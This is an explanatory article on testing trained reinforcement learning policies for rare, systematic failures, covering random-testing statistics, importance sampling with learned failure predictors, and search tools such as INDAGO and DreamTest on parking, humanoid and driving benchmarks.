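# Detecting hidden systematic failures in trained reinforcement learning policies

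## Why a policy with high scores can keep failing in the same way

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns to act by trial and error. The agent repeatedly observes its environment, takes an action and receives a reward, a number that rates the immediate result. Nobody tells it the correct action, so it must learn from the rewards alone. But an action that earns a high immediate reward can lead to a bad outcome later. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) gives the example of a drone that serves phone users on the ground. Staying above a dense cluster of users earns a high reward at first, but if the battery is low, the mission fails.

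Training produces a policy, a rule that maps what the agent observes to what it does. In most current systems this rule is a neural network, and people can't tell what the agent will do in a given case just by reading the network, so they have to run it and watch. An episode is one complete run, which ends when the agent finishes the task, fails or reaches a time limit. An episode's configuration is the group of settings that define it, such as the starting pose of a robot, the shape of a road or the layout of a maze. The training distribution is the range of situations that the agent meets in training and how often each one occurs.

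An episode's return is the sum of its rewards, often with later rewards weighted less. Training raises the average return, and evaluation usually measures the same quantity. Engineers run the finished policy on new configurations from the same distribution and report the mean return. This mean is a reasonable summary of typical performance, but it is a poor way to find rare failures.

Lin, Meng and Zheng (2026), in *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, trained an agent on Cart Pole, an exercise in which a cart moves left and right to keep a hinged pole upright. The return is the number of steps the pole stays up, and the episode stops at 500. The agent failed in 226 of 100,000 randomly chosen starts. Even if all those failures had scored zero, the average would still have been 498.9 out of 500. Every passing run scores exactly 500, whether the pole stood steady throughout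 or nearly fell, so individual scores can't be used to identify near failures either.

### Accidents and systematic failures

Suppose two policies each fail one test in a thousand. The first policy's failures are isolated accidents, caused by bursts of noise that make it fail once in a thousand attempts in any configuration. The second policy has a systematic failure. It fails every time in one kind of configuration, which makes up a thousandth of the tests, and never fails in any other.

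A count of failures cannot show whether a policy fails with a small probability on every configuration or fails every time on a small fraction of them. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) defines f(x) as the probability that the policy fails on configuration x, averaged over any remaining randomness in the agent and the environment. The failure rate p is the average of f(x) over the distribution of configurations. Random testing, which means running the policy on configurations drawn at random and counting failures, estimates p, which can be the same in both cases.

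The difference matters once the policy is in use. If the bad configuration makes up a tenth of real cases, the second policy fails one time in ten, while the first still fails one time in a thousand. If someone can cause the bad configuration deliberately, they can make the second policy fail whenever they want.

Real policies show both clustered and scattered failures. Lin and colleagues tested four well-trained agents, which failed between 56 and 226 times per 100,000 random configurations. They also mapped the failures of agents trained with eight different algorithms on three of the tasks. Many failures formed solid clusters, which they call "block-shaped", and within a given task the clusters appeared in similar places whichever algorithm was used. In Mountain Car, where an underpowered car has to rock its way out of a valley, one agent's failures clustered around cases where the car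 started at rest near a particular point on the slope. Other failures were scattered, or "point-shaped". A cluster is good evidence of a systematic failure, but a lone point is harder to interpret because it may be a one-off or the only sampled member of a very small cluster.

### Four ways for a failure to stay hidden

The simplest reason is rarity. The situation in which the policy fails is part of the test distribution, but it occurs so seldom that the tests miss it. Uesato and colleagues examined a simulated humanoid that fell about once in 110,000 episodes, and few people run that many.

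Training and tests can also share a coincidence. If every training level in a game has its goal at the right-hand end, "go right" and "go to the goal" earn the same rewards in every episode, so training favours neither. If the test levels come from the same generator, a policy that has learned "go right" passes them all. An agent in the game CoinRun learned to pursue the wrong goal in this way. Bista lists the wider problem, overfitting to one scenario or one simulator seed, among the field's common failure modes.

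When a policy interacts with other agents, their behavior largely determines the situations it faces. A policy trained by playing against copies of itself sees the positions those copies produce, and evaluating it against similar players produces similar positions. If it would lose to a line of play that no sensible opponent would try, that weakness can go undetected for years. The Go program KataGo plays far above human level, and researchers found its best-known weakness by training an opponent to beat it.

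A test run can also be too short to reveal a failure. In the experiments of Lin and colleagues, a Cart Pole agent passes if it survives 500 steps, and a walking humanoid passes if it survives 1,000. A cart that drifts slowly towards the end of its track and would leave it at step 600 therefore passes. Many real tasks have no natural end; Bista mentions traffic control and the cooling of data centres. If training episodes stop at the same limit as the tests, the policy has also had no practice at whatever comes afterwards.

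More tests of the same kind help with rarity but do little or nothing for the other three. If the goal always lies on the right during testing, the dangerous opponent never appears, or episodes end at step 500, the failure rate under the test distribution may be exactly zero, in which case even a million more episodes would not reveal the failure.

### The arithmetic of random testing

If a policy fails each test independently with probability p, it passes N tests in a row with probability (1 − p)^N. From this we can calculate how many tests we need for a given chance of seeing a rare failure.

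If a policy fails on one configuration in 10,000, the chance of seeing no failures in 3,000 random tests is 0.9999^3000, or about 74%. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, a team needs about 30,000 tests, the point at which 0.9999^N drops to 0.05.

The same formula also gives an upper bound on the failure rate p when a policy passes all N tests. The bound is the largest p that would still produce such a record at least 5% of the time. Setting (1 − p)^N = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives N × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is about 3/N. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

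| Random tests | Chance of seeing no failure if p is 1 in 10,000 | 95% upper bound on p if every test passes |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 90% | about 1 in 330 |
| 3,000 | 74% | 1 in 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 37% | about 1 in 3,300 |
| 30,000 | 5% | 1 in 10,000 |

So the team with 3,000 clean tests can say that the failure rate is probably below 1 in 1,000, but not that the policy never fails. Medicine has the same problem with side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to combining the results of drug studies, recommends the same rule for trials in which nobody came to harm. It also recommends asking how thoroughly the investigators looked for harm, how many patients they studied and for how long. These are also good questions for a team with a clean test record.

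According to *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, a robot that completes 20 trials without a failure could still have a failure rate as high as 13.9%, and one that completes 50 could have a rate as high as 5.8%. Uesato and colleagues imagine a car company for which a single crash outweighs 100 million miles of good driving. The company has to know that its cars crash less than once per 100 million miles, which by the rule of three takes about 300 million test miles without a crash.

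Tests that do produce failures need a slightly longer calculation. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026), a procedure for accepting or rejecting policies bought from outside suppliers, uses the Clopper–Pearson bound, which finds the largest failure probability p compatible with k failures in N tests. The bound is exact for any number of tests, whereas the usual bell-curve approximation is least accurate for failure rates near zero. The procedure also computes a guaranteed lower bound on the average return, which can be far below the measured average when very bad outcomes are possible. One simulated robot had a mean return of about 26 over 10,000 episodes with slight actuator noise, but its guaranteed lower bound was about −274 because the calculation has to allow for the whole range of returns an episode might produce.

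All of this rests on two conditions, one of which is that the trials are independent. GS and colleagues ensure this by resetting the simulator and drawing fresh randomness for every episode, which is easy in software. *Physical AI* warns that robot trials may share a set-up, an operator or one long session. Fifty such trials carry less information than 50 independent ones.

The other condition, which causes more problems in practice, is that the bound holds only for the distribution that the tests came from. GS and colleagues ran a policy for a simulated car through 10,000 episodes without a single failure at its task, which puts the failure rate below 0.04%. When they added random noise to the car's observations, at an intensity of 5% on a scale tied to each sensor's range, the policy failed at its task in 70% of episodes. Noise of the same intensity on the car's actions, with clean observations,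 caused no task failures. Each statistic was correct for the conditions tested, but the clean result gave no indication that observation noise would cause failures and action noise would not.

### What counts as a failure

Counting failures requires a rule for deciding whether an episode was a failure, which software testers call a test oracle. Uesato and colleagues count a failure when their humanoid robot's head drops below a fixed height, which means it has fallen, or when their racing car hits a wall. In Mountain Car, Lin and colleagues count a failure when the car needs more than 200 steps to reach the flag.

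Every testing method depends on what it counts as a failure, however it picks configurations. The task oracle for the car policy that had no task failures in 10,000 episodes ignored safety costs, the penalties that the simulator records for unsafe behaviour. When GS and colleagues also counted every episode in which those costs exceeded a set budget, the same policy failed in 19.5% of the same noise-free episodes. A policy for a simulated four-legged robot failed its task in 1.5% of episodes but exceeded the safety budget in 99.8%. Its training had not penalised safety costs, so this was a systematic failure in nearly every configuration, and a task score would not have shown it at all.

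An oracle that checks only safety will pass a useless agent that ends every episode at once, because that agent never exceeds the safety budget. GS and colleagues therefore count an episode as a failure if the agent misses its goal or exceeds the budget. The oracle should also allow for failures that no policy could avoid, such as when a pole starts in a state from which it cannot be kept upright. Lin and colleagues accept a configuration as a valid test only if some sequence of actions passes it, and they supply separate agents to check that the failures they report were avoidable.

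### What the tester can see

Random testing uses the same episodes to find failures and to measure their rate, which is part of why it needs so many. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) treats three tasks separately: finding any failure, finding the most likely failure and estimating the probability of failure. A tester who only wants to find any failure can use failure search, which means choosing configurations deliberately rather than at random so as to find failures in few episodes. The share of failures among these tests then no longer estimates the failure rate, at least without a correction for how the tester chose them.

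How well a tester can choose configurations depends on how much access they have. With the least access, the tester can only set a configuration, run the episode and learn whether the policy passed. Random testing and the method of Lin and colleagues need only this much, though the latter also relies on a person's judgement of which configurations are hard. Several rival methods also record states, actions or rewards during the episode and use them to guide the search. But on Cart Pole, where all passing runs earn the same reward, the reward-guided methods needed more tests than random testing to find a first failure.

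A tester who can query the policy, by feeding in observations and reading off actions, can do more. Buyers often have only this access, because suppliers protect their designs by delivering a sealed program or a remote service. GS and colleagues needed only this access to corrupt the observations going in and the actions coming out. A tester who also has the network's weights can use other methods, such as computing gradients, which show how a small change to the input would alter the network's output.

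The training record lists configurations on which earlier, weaker versions of the policy failed. For a policy that now fails once in 100,000 episodes, these may be the only known failures. *DreamTest* (2026) describes a search method that starts from such records and warns of two problems. A label from training can be out of date, because the policy may have since learned to handle that configuration, and a search that starts from known failures may simply repeat them. The method therefore runs each configuration again with the final policy and counts only new failures.

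## Finding rare falls and crashes of humanoid and racing agents

The idea of using the training record to find a finished agent's failures dates from 2018. Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind had two agents that seldom failed, and they wanted to find the remaining failures and measure how often they occurred without running hundreds of thousands of episodes. Biagiola and Tonella call the work of Uesato and colleagues the most similar to their own and use its method as their baseline in *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models* (2023).

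One agent drives a car in TORCS, a racing simulator, and earns reward for moving forward along the track. The other controls a simulated humanoid and earns reward for staying on its feet. The configuration is the shape of the track for the driving agent and the starting pose for the humanoid. A computer can detect a crash or a fall without human judgement, so the only difficulty is that failures are rare.

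Training the humanoid took about 300,000 episodes. If a team ran another 300,000 as random tests, which most teams would think excessive, it should expect 2.7 falls at a rate of one per 110,000 episodes. The chance of seeing none is about 6.5%. A more typical team would see two or three falls, which is too few to tell a rate of 1 in 50,000 from a rate of 1 in 300,000.

### Learning from weaker versions of the agent

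To do better, the tester needs to know which starting configurations are dangerous. A neural network can learn to estimate the failure probability f(x) of each start x from examples that did and did not end in failure.

The finished agent almost never fails, so it provides too few examples to train a predictor. Collecting a hundred falls from the humanoid would take about 11 million episodes, and a team that could run that many would not need a predictor.

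Uesato and colleagues instead took the examples from the training record, where weaker versions of the agent fall far more often, so they didn't have to run any extra episodes to collect them. They call this a continuation approach because it starts with the easier problem of finding where weak agents fail, then uses the answer to help find where the final agent fails.

Some outcomes from earlier in training no longer hold for the finished agent, so the predictor receives both the starting configuration and information about the agent, such as how far training had progressed and how much random noise was being added to the agent's actions. The predictor can then learn how the danger of a starting configuration changes as the agent improves. At test time, the tester enters the values that describe the finished agent.

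The search for a failure then goes as follows:

1. Draw a large number of starting configurations at random from the usual distribution.
2. Score all of them with the predictor, which takes almost no time compared with a simulated episode.
3. Run the agent from the start with the highest score.
4. If the agent passes, draw a new set and repeat.

An agent might fail in 1% of episodes from hard starts and in one in a million from easy ones. If 1% of starts are hard, random testing finds a failure about once in 9,900 episodes. A tester could instead draw 500 candidate starts for each test and run the one the predictor ranks as most likely to fail. The 500 will include at least one hard start 99% of the time, and if the predictor ranks it above the easy ones, the agent fails about once in 100 tests.

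This works as long as the predictor ranks the starting conditions correctly. Because it was trained on weaker agents, its estimates may all be far too high for the final agent, but multiplying every estimate by a thousand does not change the ranking.

The method scores randomly drawn starts instead of searching directly for the start with the highest possible score. Vardhan and Sztipanovits (2022), who tested the method independently in *Rare event failure test case generation in Learning-Enabled-Controllers*, point out that maximising a neural network's output exactly is not feasible, and that the scores are only approximate anyway. Drawing candidates from the usual distribution also guarantees that any failure the method finds could have come up in ordinary testing.

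### Recovering the failure rate

Uesato and colleagues used importance sampling, a standard statistical technique, to estimate the failure rate from deliberately chosen tests. The tester draws starts from a distribution q(x) that favours dangerous ones, then corrects for this by weighting each failure by p(x)/q(x), where p(x) is the probability that ordinary random testing would pick start x. If the tester is 50 times as likely to pick a start as random testing is, a failure on that start counts as one fiftieth of a failure.

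They draw tests in proportion to p(x)·√f(x), with the predictor's estimate standing in for the true f(x). In practice a tester can do this by drawing starts at random and keeping each one with probability √f(x). Here is the calculation for the agent with hard and easy starts, assuming that the predictor is right and the tester runs 10,000 tests:

| | Hard starts | Easy starts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
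| Share of ordinary cases, p | 1% | 99% | 100% |
| Failure probability, f | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | |
| p × √f | 0.00100 | 0.00099 | 0.00199 |
| Share of tests, q | 50.25% | 49.75% | 100% |
| Expected failures | 50.25 | 0.005 | 50.25 |
| Weight of each failure, p/q | 0.0199 | 1.99 | |
| Expected failures after weighting | 1.00 | 0.01 | 1.01 |

The share of hard starts rises from 1% of cases to about half of all tests. In 10,000 tests, the tester sees about 50 failures instead of the one that random testing would produce. After weighting, those 50 failures count as 1.01, which gives the true failure rate of 1.01 in 10,000.

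The weights make the estimate correct on average even when the predictor is wrong, as long as every start that can fail has some chance of being selected. The expected value of a weighted test is the sum over all starts of q·(p/q)·f. The q cancels, leaving the sum of p·f, which is the failure rate. A bad predictor still makes the estimate noisier, sometimes disastrously so.

The square root comes from minimising that noise. For a given number of tests, the spread of the estimate depends on the average square of a weighted outcome, which is the sum of p²·f/q. Because the values of q must add up to 1, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality shows that this sum is at least the square of the sum of p·√f, and it reaches that minimum when q is proportional to p·√f. In the example, the minimum is 0.00199², or about 4 in a million, while random testing gives about 100 in a million. The tester therefore needs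 about 1/25 as many tests for the same precision.

Leaving out the root and testing in proportion to p·f would be no more precise than random testing. It would put 99% of the tests on hard starts and find about twice as many failures as the root rule does, but with q proportional to p·f, the sum in the formula equals the failure rate, as it does for random testing. Failures from easy starts would be so rare in the tests, and have such a large weight (about 100), that they would account for nearly all the variance. If every start either always failed or always passed, f would be 0 or 1 and the root would make no difference.

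### How many episodes the method saved

| | Racing car | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Median episodes to find a failure, random testing | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| Median episodes to find a failure, with the predictor | 5 | 33 |
| Episodes for a reliable failure rate, random testing | 11,000 | 510,000 |
| Episodes for a reliable failure rate, with weighted tests | 750 | 15,000 |

The search for failures became 200 times more efficient for the car and more than 3,000 times more efficient for the humanoid. In *Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models*, Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues at DeepMind (2019) report that they found failures in minutes that would otherwise have taken days to uncover.

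The savings for rate estimates are much smaller, about 15-fold and 34-fold. This is expected, because a search can concentrate on the worst starts, while estimating the rate also requires testing starts that look safe in case they contribute to the total. The standard for a "reliable" estimate is also modest. At one fall per 110,000 episodes, 510,000 random episodes contain between four and five falls on average, and a count that small can easily be wrong by a factor of two.

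Still, a rough estimate is often enough to choose between agents. Uesato and colleagues compared 50 agents and found that random testing could not rank 36 of them. If two agents pass every test, a developer has to guess which is safer, even if one is a hundred times more likely to fail. Tests that concentrate on dangerous starts can distinguish such agents because they produce failures to count.

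### Does a finished agent fail like its predecessors?

Everything above assumes that the starting conditions that made earlier versions of the agent fail resemble those that make the finished agent fail. This isn't guaranteed, because training might remove every old weakness and leave a new one somewhere else.

Taken literally, the assumption means that the finished agent fails from the same starts as earlier versions. A tester can check this by rerunning the finished agent on every start where an earlier version failed, and Uesato and colleagues included this replay of training failures as a baseline. According to Vardhan and Sztipanovits, a well-trained agent generally passes all of these tests because it has learned from those failures. In one parking benchmark, *DreamTest* counted 71 recorded failures that the final agent passes. The assumption therefore needs to be about kinds of starts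 rather than individual ones. Unlike replay, a predictor can give a high score to a pose that no version of the agent ever started from, if it resembles poses that caused falls.

The results for the humanoid and the racing car are good evidence that the assumption holds. A predictor that had learned nothing relevant would have done no better than random testing, and the gap between 33 episodes and 110,000 is too large to be luck. But these are only two tasks, and the people who designed the method also chose them.

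Vardhan and Sztipanovits tried the method on an agent that brakes a car when it detects an obstacle 100 metres ahead. In the simpler task, only the car's initial speed varied. In the harder one, the road also had a patch whose friction, size and position changed from episode to episode. They trained the predictor on only the last part of the training record, because the earliest versions of the agent crashed too often to be informative. They used the last 300 of 5,000 episodes in the simpler task and the last 5,000 of 15,000 in the harder one. Then they searched for 100 failures in each task.

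The search still found failures much faster than random testing. It took an average of 6 episodes per failure in the simpler task and 36 in the harder one, compared with 10,738 and 22,252 for random testing. However, the quality of the predictor varied a lot between training runs. Vardhan and Sztipanovits attribute this to policies not improving steadily. An agent can get worse for a while or drift to a different way of braking, so its earlier failures may be a poor guide to its final ones. They tried to smooth the learning by limiting the size of each policy update, but this had little effect on the predictor.

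They also fitted a statistical model, a mixture of bell curves, to the same recorded failures and drew new tests from it. In the harder task, this method found a failure every 4 episodes, fewer than the predictor needed. In the simpler one, it took 3,991 episodes on average. They say the method does poorly when the failures in the training record lie far from the finished agent's real ones. Alternating between the two methods, and updating the bell curves with each new failure the predictor found, worked best overall, taking 3 and 5 episodes per failure.

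That update adds failures of the finished agent, so the search depends less on the old ones. He, Tian and colleagues (2026) go further in *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model*, learning only from the policy they are currently testing. Their simulated four-legged robot failed about 3.6 times in 10,000 runs over uneven terrain. They ran the current policy, trained a risk score on the outcomes and used it to choose difficult terrain for both further training and testing. They collected new outcomes after each round of training. For the final measurements, they ran about 120,000 episodes on terrain chosen this way and weighted the failures as described above.

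This avoids the assumption about predecessors, but only because the robot fails often enough to learn from, about once every 2,800 episodes (3.6 in 10,000). If it failed as rarely as the humanoid, once in 110,000 episodes, there would be too few failures to learn from, and the weaker versions would again be the only good source of examples.

### What the predictor may miss

If the predictor could predict one kind of fall very well but another not at all, the search would still produce failures every few episodes. It would therefore look very successful, and the missing kind of fall would be hard to notice.

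Uesato and colleagues use their rate estimates to check whether the predictor misses many dangerous starts. If it gave low scores to a large share of them, tests would seldom reach those starts, and each failure there would carry a large weight. The estimated rate would then vary widely between batches of tests and take a great many episodes to settle. For the humanoid, 15,000 weighted episodes gave as reliable an estimate as 510,000 random ones. This suggests that the predictor has good coverage, meaning that it gives reasonable scores to most of the dangerous starts.

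The argument is sensible, but it works only if there are enough tests for the missing failures to show up, or if the true rate is known from somewhere else. We can see why by adding a third group to the earlier example, making up one start in 1,000. Earlier versions of the agent handled these starts well, but the finished agent fails on them one time in ten. The predictor scores them as easy, yet they double the true failure rate, from about 1 to about 2 in 10,000.

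In 10,000 weighted tests, about five will come from the new group, with an average of half a failure among them. The probability that there will be none is about 60%. The tester then reports a rate of 1 in 10,000, half the true figure, and the margin of error looks small because the estimate is based on 50 observed failures. If there is one failure in the group, its weight of 2 raises the estimate to 3 in 10,000. The estimate is correct when averaged over many batches, but is likely to be wrong for any single batch. Ordinary random testing would find an average of one failure of this kind in 10,000 tests, twice as many as weighted testing.

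Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) call this under-coverage in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*. They study rare outputs of language models, where the same mathematics applies, and warn that under-coverage can lead to enormous weights or to an estimate that collapses even though the tests produce plenty of failures.

In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) trained a language model to write secure code, then made a more failure-prone version by undoing part of that training. They collected insecure programs from this version and weighted them to estimate how often the secure model would write such programs. They also counted the secure model's failures directly, which took far more samples.

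On one task the direct count gave a failure rate of about 1.2 in 10,000, and the weighted estimate was 1.3% of that. Its 95% interval ran from only 0.8% to 2% of the direct count, so the calculation gave no sign that the estimate was too low by a factor of nearly 80. None of the secure model's failing programs had appeared among the relative's failures, and an interval computed by resampling a batch can't account for failures missing from that batch. For seven of the twelve estimated rates, at least 90% of the secure model's failures did have a match in the relative's batch, and the weighted estimates were between 0.80 and 1.37 times the direct count. However, identifying these cases required the direct count.

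This problem is smaller for the humanoid and the racing car, where the weaker agents only influence which starts the tester tries. The finished agent always does the run, so its new failures can appear on any start tried. The tester risks missing only failures from starts it hardly ever tries.

Uesato and colleagues recommend running ordinary random tests alongside the guided ones, in case the failure predictor is poor. If the tester alternates between guided and random episodes, finding a failure takes at most about twice as many episodes as random testing alone, however bad the predictor is. That overhead is small given that a good predictor can reduce the number of episodes by a factor of several thousand.

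Mixing in random tests also limits the weights. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026), which studies rare errors of language models, uses this technique under the name defensive sampling. If half of all tests are random, every start is at least half as likely in the tests as in ordinary use, so no weight can exceed 2. Without the mixing, if a predictor scored the third group in the example at 1 in 10 billion, that group would get one test in 200,000, and each failure there would have a weight of about 200. With it, the group gets at least one test in 2,000. For their walking robot, He and colleagues take a similar precaution, but they spread only 1% of the probability evenly over all terrain, which allows much larger weights.

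Random tests are still slow to find rare failures that the predictor misses. If the humanoid had a new kind of fall that happened once in 110,000 episodes and the predictor missed it completely, a tester who alternated between random tests and tests chosen by the predictor would need about 220,000 episodes on average to see it once. Kohli and colleagues concede that no amount of testing can formally guarantee how a system will behave, and DeepMind also worked on methods for proving that a network can never produce certain outputs.

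## Learned predictors and spread-out tests for parking, walking and driving agents

Uesato and colleagues drew starting configurations at random and tested the agent on the one with the highest predicted risk. If dangerous configurations are very rare, even a large random sample may not contain one. Biagiola and Tonella therefore built a tool, INDAGO, that takes an existing configuration and keeps changing it until the agent's predicted chance of failure is high.

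They tried it on three simulated agents, and other researchers have since used the same three tasks as shared benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Task | What a configuration sets | What counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parking | Park a car in a given slot | The target slot, which of the 20 slots are occupied, the car's starting position and heading | The car hits a parked vehicle or runs out of time |
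| Humanoid | Keep a walking robot upright for 300 steps | 47 starting positions and speeds of the body and joints | The robot falls |
| DonkeyCar | Drive along a track using camera images | 12 track elements that fix the straights and bends | The car leaves the road |

### How INDAGO builds a test

INDAGO's predictor, like that of Uesato and colleagues, is a neural network that learns from the training log. Software testers call it a surrogate model because it stands in for running the test. Biagiola and Tonella leave out the uninformative earliest episodes and give the remaining failures extra weight because they are rare.

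The resulting predictors were not very accurate. In Parking, the agent had really failed in only 24% of the configurations that the predictor marked as failures, and the predictor caught only 17% of all failures. The DonkeyCar predictor was about as bad, while the Humanoid predictor reached 62% and 48%. One reason is that an agent in training acts partly at random to explore, so some of its failures have little to do with the configuration. But a search can work with a poor predictor, as long as changes that raise the predicted risk usually raise the real risk too.

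INDAGO can search by hill climbing or with a genetic algorithm. Hill climbing makes several small changes to one configuration, keeps the version with the highest predicted risk and repeats. The genetic algorithm does this with a population of configurations and also swaps parts between them. INDAGO can choose what to change by computing which setting affects the predicted risk most.

Both searches can start from failures in the training log. The finished agent may only barely handle those configurations, so a small change can make it fail again. For example, an agent that has learned to park in a crowded row might still fail if the car starts facing away from its slot.

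Biagiola and Tonella gave INDAGO and the method of Uesato and colleagues the same computing time to choose each test. These are the average numbers of failures per 100 tests:

| Method | Parking | Humanoid | DonkeyCar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Random draws ranked by the predictor | 13 | 1 | 5 |
| INDAGO, hill climbing from old failures | 13 | 3 | 11 |
| INDAGO, genetic algorithm from old failures | 27 | 4 | 42 |
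| Replaying old failures unchanged | 31 | 1 | 13 |

Ranking random draws works well in Parking, where valid layouts are quick to generate. Humanoid has 47 continuous settings, which allow so many combinations that random draws don't often find one that causes a failure. A DonkeyCar road must not cross itself and needs at least three bends, so altering a valid road is quicker than generating one from scratch.

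The failures were also avoidable. When Biagiola and Tonella resumed training on the failing configurations, each agent learned to complete them.

### Many failures of the same kind

In DonkeyCar, the genetic algorithm found 42 failures and hill climbing found 11, but most of the genetic algorithm's failures were of the same kind. Biagiola and Tonella grouped the failures by the path the car took and measured how evenly they were spread over the groups, from 0% (all in one group) to 100% (perfectly even). Hill climbing scored 87% and the genetic algorithm 13%. They therefore recommend hill climbing unless the tester only cares about the number of failures.

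Bartlett, Liem and Panichella (2025), in *The Pursuit of Diversity*, made variety an explicit goal of the search, as researchers have also done for football-playing agents. Their version, INDAGO-NEXUS, scores each candidate on its predicted risk and on its distance from the tests already chosen. These goals conflict, so the search keeps every candidate that no other candidate beats on both. Picking the "knee point" from these usually works best. Beyond that point, a small gain on one goal means a large loss on the other.

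In Parking, INDAGO-NEXUS found fewer failures than INDAGO's genetic algorithm, with a median of 10 against 14.5, but its failures fell into 7 groups instead of 5. When Bartlett and colleagues picked the riskiest candidate instead of the knee point, they got only 7 failures in 4 groups. In DonkeyCar, INDAGO-NEXUS found a median of 5.5 groups against INDAGO's 3, but the middle half of the runs spanned 6 groups, so a single run could easily do worse than INDAGO. In Humanoid, both tools typically found one group.

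### Old failures and out-of-date labels

In Parking, replaying old failures unchanged beat both of INDAGO's searches. A search that starts from those failures could therefore get a high failure count by hardly changing them. *DreamTest* reports an example from DonkeyCar, where a genetic algorithm produced an average of 36.8 failures in 50 tests, of which 33.0 were exact copies of recorded failures.

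The predictor in that experiment was relatively accurate, which may have made things worse. If it correctly rates the roads around a known crash as the most dangerous, nothing directs the search to other roads.

*DreamTest* therefore counts only novel failures. A failure is novel if its configuration differs from every recorded failure in at least one setting after rounding to four decimal places. This rule excludes replays but is otherwise lenient, since moving the car's starting position by a thousandth of a unit makes an old failure count as novel.

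The labels in the training log can also mislead. Earlier studies graded their predictors against the recorded outcomes, which come from many different versions of the agent. *DreamTest* checked them by running the final agent again on configurations from the log:

| | Configurations run again | Failure changed to pass | Pass changed to failure | Failure rate in the log | Failure rate of the final agent |
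|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parking | 4,547 | 71 | 20 | 2.6% | 1.4% |
| Humanoid | 10,658 | 439 | 406 | 7.0% | 6.6% |
| DonkeyCar | 5,162 | 227 | 291 | 11.5% | 12.8% |

More than half of the recorded Parking failures did not recur with the final agent, so a predictor that reproduced the log perfectly would have flagged many configurations that this agent handles well.

In the other two benchmarks, the changes largely cancelled out. Some of them are probably due to chance, because those simulators can give different results for the same configuration and each configuration was run only once. To account for this, Biagiola and Tonella ran each of their tests ten times in Humanoid and DonkeyCar and counted a failure only if the agent failed in more than half of those runs.

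### Predicting the whole episode

INDAGO's predictor guesses the outcome of an episode from its configuration alone. But the training log usually also contains the agent's observations, actions and rewards at every step. *DreamTest* uses these records to train a world model, a neural network that predicts how an episode will unfold.

At each step of the recorded episodes, the world model learns to predict the next observation, the reward, the agent's next action and whether the episode is about to end. At the final step it also learns to predict whether the episode counts as a failure. It will later have no real observations to correct it, so part of its training is to predict ahead without them.

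A tester can then score a configuration that nobody has run:

1. The world model turns the configuration into a starting state.
2. It predicts the agent's action and the resulting state, then repeats this until the episode has probably ended or reaches a time limit. The result is an imagined episode, produced without running the simulator or the real agent.
3. At each step it estimates the probability that the episode ends there and how likely such an ending is to be a failure.
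4. It combines these estimates into a failure score and averages the score over several imagined episodes, since the same start can turn out differently each time.
5. A search uses the scores to choose 50 configurations, and the tester runs the real agent on them in the simulator.

For each step of an imagined episode, the model predicts the probability that the episode ends there and the chance that such an ending is a failure. The episode's score is the sum, over all steps, of the product of these two numbers. Suppose a car may leave the road at a sharp bend, and the model gives a 30% probability that the episode ends there and a 90% chance that such an ending is a failure. Otherwise the car reaches the finish, where the chance of failure is 5%. The score is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.305.

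The weighting matters because the model has learned to predict failure only from final steps, so its predictions in the middle of an episode are unreliable. Using the highest failure prediction in the episode instead of the weighting cut the area under the precision–recall curve in Parking from 0.156 to 0.039. This area is 1 if every failure ranks above every pass, and about equal to the failure rate if the ranking is random.

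With the final agent's outcomes as labels, the world model scored 0.120 in Parking, 0.198 in Humanoid and 0.422 in DonkeyCar. The best of five predictors that used only configurations scored 0.061, 0.177 and 0.304. The world model also had the highest average score on five sets of unusual configurations, such as unfamiliar parking slots and roads with sharper bends. All these scores are far below 1.

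The gain could come from more data alone, so *DreamTest* also tested the trained model without imagined episodes. The score on the recorded labels fell from 0.393 to 0.177 in DonkeyCar. It hardly changed in Humanoid, presumably because the robot's starting pose and speed already determine most of the outcome.

Better predictions led to more novel failures per 50 tests, though the choice of search mattered a great deal. The figures below are averages for groups of ten models whose scores the search combined:

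| | Parking | Humanoid | DonkeyCar |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model, ranking random draws | 6.6 | 21.5 | 12.2 |
| World model, genetic algorithm | 10.1 | 21.4 | 3.8 |
| World model, hill climbing | 14.5 | 19.9 | 4.7 |
| Best result with any other predictor | 11.2 | 17.6 | 6.8 |

The best world-model results are 29%, 22% and 79% above the best rival results, although the Humanoid difference could be due to chance. These figures use whichever search did best on each benchmark, which a tester with a new agent would not know in advance. Hill climbing, for example, was the best search in Parking but did worse than the best rival in DonkeyCar.

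The failures were also more varied in most cases. Because this measure depends on how finely the failures are divided, *DreamTest* repeated the grouping with every number of clusters from 2 to 40. When the world model ranked random draws, its failures covered the most clusters at almost every setting in Parking and Humanoid, but in DonkeyCar only when the failures were divided into many clusters. The clear exception was the genetic algorithm in DonkeyCar, which covered an average of 1.1 clusters per run.

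### What the number of failures leaves out

In Parking, 14.5 failures in 50 tests is 29%, but the final agent failed on only 1.4% of the configurations from the log. Uesato and colleagues could correct for their choice of tests because they knew how likely they were to select each start. Hill climbing from old failures provides no such probabilities, so its count can't be converted into a failure rate. The failure scores can't be used to estimate the rate either, because the world model was trained on extra copies of failed episodes and its scores are not calibrated as probabilities.

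The number of failures found is also a poor way to compare agents. Once a search has found a small region where an agent always fails, it can find dozens of failures there. Another agent may fail more often in normal use but show fewer failures in the same number of tests, because its failures are scattered and harder to find.

A measured failure rate depends on where the configurations came from. At DonkeyCar's rate of 12.8%, 50 random tests should produce about six failures, but random testing on newly generated roads found fewer than one. The roads in the log were probably harder than those the generator usually produces.

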